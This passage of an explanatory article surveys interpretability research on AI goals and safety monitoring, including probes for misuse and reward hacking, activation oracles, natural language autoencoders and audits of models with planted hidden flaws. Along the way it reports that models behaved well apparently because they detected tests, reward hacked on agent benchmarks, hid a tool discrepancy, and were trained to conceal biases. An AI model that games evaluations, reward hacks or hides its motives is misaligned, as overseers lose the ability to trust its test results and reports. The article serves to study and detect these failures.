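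About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns that correspond to positions in the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network's most likely move there changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% when it was in the same place.

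To redirect the network, Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value. The network often headed for the matching location and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability of the correct move at one step of the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

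On a ten-step path, a value of 0.695 means only a 2.6% chance of making all ten moves without a mistake, although the network could still reach the target after a detour. These figures are therefore not success rates. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The edit seems to have changed where the network located the cheese, not whether it pursued cheese. In terms of Wentworth's formula, the researchers changed the situation and kept the goal. They came closer to switching goals in another experiment, where they added a vector for the top-right corner, which made the network more likely to go there, and could subtract a vector for the cheese at the same time. But subtracting the corner vector did not make the network avoid the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it seek cheese more. Both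 goals came from the original training, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could give the network a new one.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Mini and colleagues did not show that their network plans ahead. The puzzle game Sokoban is a better place to look for planning. In the usual research version, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

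In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network with no built-in model of the game's rules. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

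To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type, both for these vectors and for vectors of similar size from random probes.

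| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the plans affect behaviour. But a case counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level by putting all the boxes on targets, so the researchers had changed its route without changing its goal.

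In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction made the box move in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate was 82.5% when it was enough for an edit towards any one of the three alternative directions to work.

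The researchers also trained a probe for the agent's next target, which is closer to a goal than a route is. Edits based on this probe worked in only 4.6% of cases on average. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, as expected if its goal had not changed. They found no sign that the network compares the value of several plans before choosing one, but they had low confidence that it doesn't.

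In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the same kind of network. Its early weights detect boxes and targets in the image and start routes at those squares. Other weights extend the routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cut back routes that run into obstacles. Editing the channels that hold the boxes' routes produced a different chosen move in 86.3% of cases, and editing the channels that pass on the next move did so in 99.7%.

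None of these channels holds the instruction to put boxes on targets. The goal seems to be built into the weights that start and extend the routes. Every level has the same goal, so training didn't require the network to represent the goal as a separate input that researchers could replace. Even if researchers understood this planner completely, they might not be able to give it a different goal.

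### An agent with many possible goals

Thomas Bush, who led the first of these Sokoban studies, then looked for an agent with more than one task. *Searching for Goals* (Bush, 2025) describes preliminary experiments with Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards many different achievements. Gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters all require some of the same skills, such as navigation, so a general planner should be useful. Bush's agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters.

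Bush trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the state of the game, because the best next step is often obvious from it. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. He concludes that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly.

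The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. If the situation already reveals the next goal, comparing the two sets of probes can't show whether the agent also represents the goal. The failure to steer the agent is more informative, but linear probes also gave the worst steering directions in AxBench, so another way of finding directions might have worked.

Bush had more success changing the weights. He retrained copies of the agent on 12 new rewards, such as one for killing cows and one for placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. When he transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

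Unlike the Sokoban edits, these transplants changed what the agent pursued. But the weights for killing cows came from rewarding an agent for killing cows, so the method needs new training for every new goal. Wentworth's proposal would avoid this by using a concept the model already has. As with editing facts, a successful change doesn't show that the original agent stored its goals in those weights.

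Bush thinks the transplanted weights probably control reflexes. For example, training an agent to gather coal may only strengthen habits it already has around coal. All 12 rewards were for actions useful in the original game, so the experiment doesn't show the agent could pursue an unfamiliar goal. Bush found no general planner that could do so.

### Goals in language models

Bush suggests that language models may be easier to retarget because they have learned from so much text that they may already have goals about anything a developer would choose. His experiments don't test this conjecture.

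Existing evidence from language models covers only parts of the proposal. Finding directions for concepts such as truth or sycophancy is some progress on the first step, but a planner would need a target that stays the same in unfamiliar situations, and truth directions often change. The lie-detection experiments on hidden goals don't show where a model represents its goal or which part of the model acts on it.

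People can work towards almost any objective an employer gives them, and Wentworth takes this as a sign that they have a retargetable search process. Language models can take on new tasks from a prompt, which gives some reason to expect that they have one too. But this flexibility could also come from a large collection of specialised habits, and researchers can't tell from it where to edit the model.

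The task in the prompt may not be the model's outermost goal either. If a researcher found the Bird Labs model's representation of a customer's request and replaced it, the answer might change topic but still include the promotion.

Nobody appears to have located a general search process in a language model, let alone connected a chosen concept to one. In *The Plan*, Wentworth still intends to retarget the search, but his research focuses on the theory of abstraction, which he considers the main unsolved problem in reliably identifying a model's concepts.

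## Targeted search compared with full reverse-engineering

Retargeting a planner would take both approaches. A targeted search might find the concept to use as the goal, but researchers would probably have to reverse-engineer the planner to know where to connect that concept. In most other work, researchers choose one approach, and they disagree about which deserves the effort.

Targeted searches take far less work. Zou and colleagues could find a direction with as few as five pairs of prompts, and anyone can check a direction by counting its errors on labelled examples. The *Fact Finding* team spent six or seven months studying how one model recalls which sport an athlete plays, and never found the algorithm. But when reverse-engineering works, as it did for modular addition, it shows how the network gets from input to output, so researchers can predict what the network will do on inputs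 they have never tried.

### How complete an explanation has to be

To check an explanation of how part of a network works, researchers can replace that part with a program that does only what the explanation describes. They then measure how well the network still predicts text:

share explained = (L(average) − L(program)) / (L(average) − L(original)).

L is the prediction error, measured with the part's output fixed at its average, with the program replacing the part, and with the original part in place. If these errors are 4.0, 3.2 and 3.0, the explanation accounts for 80% of what the part contributes.

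Researchers compared such scores in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older online dialogue that used GPT-4 as its example of an advanced model. They put the score at 10–20% for a popular explanation of "induction heads", attention heads that continue repeated patterns. For a GPT-2 small head that suppresses copying from earlier text, one explanation scored 77%, but a more specific one scored only 30–40%.

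A sceptic in the dialogue thought large models would need about 99%. By this measure GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well even if it accounted for grammar but left out whatever makes GPT-4 more capable. A defender replied that understanding one important mechanism can be useful without understanding the rest. Replacing a part also disturbs the others, which can lower the score even if the explanation is right. But the defender conceded that ruling out deception by listing every feature in a model would probably take about 99.9%.

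Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that complete explanations may be unattainable. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

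They add that past methods have a poor record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, but they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A months-long study of Chinchilla found neurons that seemed to perform one task, but the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. The article instead recommends the approach in *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote.

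A language model is too large for one person to keep a full explanation of it in mind, but engineers work on programs too large to memorise by looking up the part they need. Compression is a bigger problem for targeted methods than for full reverse-engineering. A truth direction reduces thousands of numbers to one score, and truth probes failed on unusual cases such as statements that required counting. Interpretability's poor record is a stronger argument against full reverse-engineering, but the failure of saliency maps is weak evidence because they were not designed to recover an algorithm.

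### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide better units for reverse-engineering models than neurons. According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

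Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they began by improving measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and he doubts he learned much from it. They then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. Linear probes and steering vectors did better when the team already knew roughly which concept they wanted to detect or change. *AxBench* had found a similar gap in detecting known concepts. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses when the team didn't know what was happening inside a model.

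Nanda calls his team's new approach pragmatic interpretability. The team starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable task that stands in for it. Exploratory work gets about two weeks before the team looks for a task to test its findings on. Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in testing, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. This seemed to stop the model from detecting the tests, so the researchers could try them again. Nanda thinks ambitious reverse-engineering was of no use for this problem.

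These comparisons are good evidence that a developer who can name a concept and label examples of it should try a probe first. They cover only one tool, so they don't show that reverse-engineering can't work.

### Probes for misuse and cheating

Google has put this into practice with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Using a second language model to check every prompt could double the cost of running Gemini, while a probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

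The researchers had most trouble with long prompts, where a harmful request might appear among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Suppose that in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, ten in a row score 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.008, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the request. The probe they chose takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 8.

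Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long innocent prompt has more tokens that could score high. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long innocent prompts. The table compares the chosen probe with a standard linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt.

| Type of error | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
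|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags an ordinary long prompt | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses a long attack | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses an attack using a known jailbreak | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
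| Misses an attack that Gemini has disguised as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The chosen probe caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

The probe and the language model work better together. If the probe classifies the clear cases and the uncertain ones go to Flash, the combination can have a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

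A security expert can usually recognise a request for help with an attack by reading it, so this concept is easy to label. The results don't show that a probe would do as well on a concept that only the activations could reveal.

Goodfire, which sells an interpretability product called Silico, reports finding a less visible concept, reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) gives reward-hacking rates of 50–96% for three leading open models on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying remembered solutions, so the rates may include behaviour that many people wouldn't call cheating.

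Goodfire's researchers computed a direction as the difference between average activations on simple artificial coding examples. To check what it represented, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers designed to do well only on speed tests, and another an image-converting program that hid information it would need later. The direction therefore responds to more than the wording of code. But these passages are about cheating, and a model can read or write about cheating without doing it.

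Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. If so, developers could use the probes to stop a training run or repair a faulty task before a model learns to exploit it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim, so independent tests would be especially useful.

### Concepts nobody thought to name

For both sets of probes, someone first chose what to look for. Reverse-engineering starts from a network's components instead, so it might reveal a danger or concept that nobody has named.

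In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so the analogy suits top-down work better. They also argue that developers can set safety objectives and check a model's representations against them directly. This is reasonable for known dangers, but developers can't set objectives for failures that nobody has anticipated.

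Reverse-engineering also depends partly on human concepts. A researcher has to recognise what a component does, and researchers could recognise the Fourier method in the addition network because mathematicians already had a name for it. Several newer methods turn a network's activations into words, so that researchers can look for unexpected concepts without reverse-engineering the network.

### Activation oracles

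An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers give it a question along with placeholder tokens, and add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| v/|v|.

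This scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a similar effect. The oracle then trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Once the oracle is trained, a researcher can ask it about a new concept without training a new probe.

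An oracle can also answer open-ended questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each trained model and the original on the same harmless prompts, subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's, and gave the oracle the difference. They then asked it what was happening in the text. An auditing agent could identify the subject of the bad advice from the oracle's replies, even though the researchers had not named it in the question.

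In another test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned not to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It was wrong in most cases, and oracles usually give an answer even when there is little evidence for it.

An oracle's correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models that had learned facts about fictional people. The prompt gave only a person's name, so the answer wasn't in the text. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. This suggests that oracles can recover some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

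An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. As *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. The wording of a question may influence the answer too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model represents its situation as evaluation or deployment, presents the two options in both orders, and averages the results.

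### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation h, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The researchers measure accuracy as

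1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers used NLAs to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess users' native languages. They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. With an activation oracle, they would have struggled to think of the right question to ask.

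Many of the details in these descriptions are false. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time and specific details only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They could check only claims about the text, though, and there is no comparable source for checking a description of what a model is planning or suspects.

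Editing a description gives some causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of its activations. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some lines were odd.

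Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate in ordinary coding conversations was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations.

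The rate generally fell when the researchers rewrote test questions as casual requests, but it would also fall if the descriptions reflected only the format of a test, which is the problem Devbunova found with probes. Steering is better evidence because it leaves the test's prompt unchanged. Adding a direction for being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

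An NLA doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, a reverse-engineering method that traces how sparse autoencoder features affect an output. A feature for "ends in 91", active since the original question, had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool. A lie detector might have flagged the reply, but it wouldn't have shown how these two features affected the answer.

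NLAs also take much more compute to run than probes. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs still depend on human concepts, since the descriptions are in ordinary language, and they might leave out anything that words can't express. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries by another Claude model, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text.

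### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a method that turns activations into lists of words without training another language model. The Jacobian lens measures which words an activation generally makes a model more likely to produce. At each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

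The derivative is a table showing how much each number in the final activation changes when a number at layer ℓ changes slightly. J(ℓ) is the average of this table over 1,000 prompts, and it includes effects on later tokens. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), then applying the model's usual output step, gives a ranking of words. Averaging picks out words that the model is disposed to produce in many contexts, even if it doesn't produce them in this one.

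The lens can show words that nobody had to choose in advance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In safety tests the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

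Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the global workspace, a proposed hub in the brain that makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. In its example, people are aware of a plan to go shopping but usually not of the adjustments that keep them upright. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which supports the claim that the model uses these representations.

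Most of a model's features lie outside this workspace, so the lens would not show a harmful process that never reached it. The basic version of the lens can show only single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The words it lists can also be ambiguous. For example, "fake" might mean that the model represents the whole scenario as a test, or only one document as forged.

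### Audits of models with planted flaws

An audit tests whether these methods help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong. In 2025 Marks and colleagues built a model organism for such audits by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fictional research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. In an earlier study, auditing agents identified the hidden motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional research, but failed with one whose training data left it out. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a way to search the training data.

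Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents an NLA trained without those documents. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Agents that could only chat with the model and use the NLA succeeded in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder, while agents with only chat or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. But the NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained some of this knowledge. Agents that could search the documents from the organism's initial training did well without an NLA, and for them it was almost a distraction. The output of NLAs at a later layer included individual biases but not the motive connecting them.

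Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many more flaws in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
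|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools didn't use the model's internals. Steering towards honesty was worse than having no extra tool, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the better internal methods and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

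Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from documents describing the behaviour and had only the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned the flaw from example conversations. Tools that helped on the easier models often reduced success on harder ones.

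Some of the low scores may come from the agent rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes barely used a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. The test also favours methods that work through conversation, because every model in AuditBench shows its hidden behaviour when given a suitable prompt. Those methods would find little in a model that behaved well on every prompt the auditor tried.
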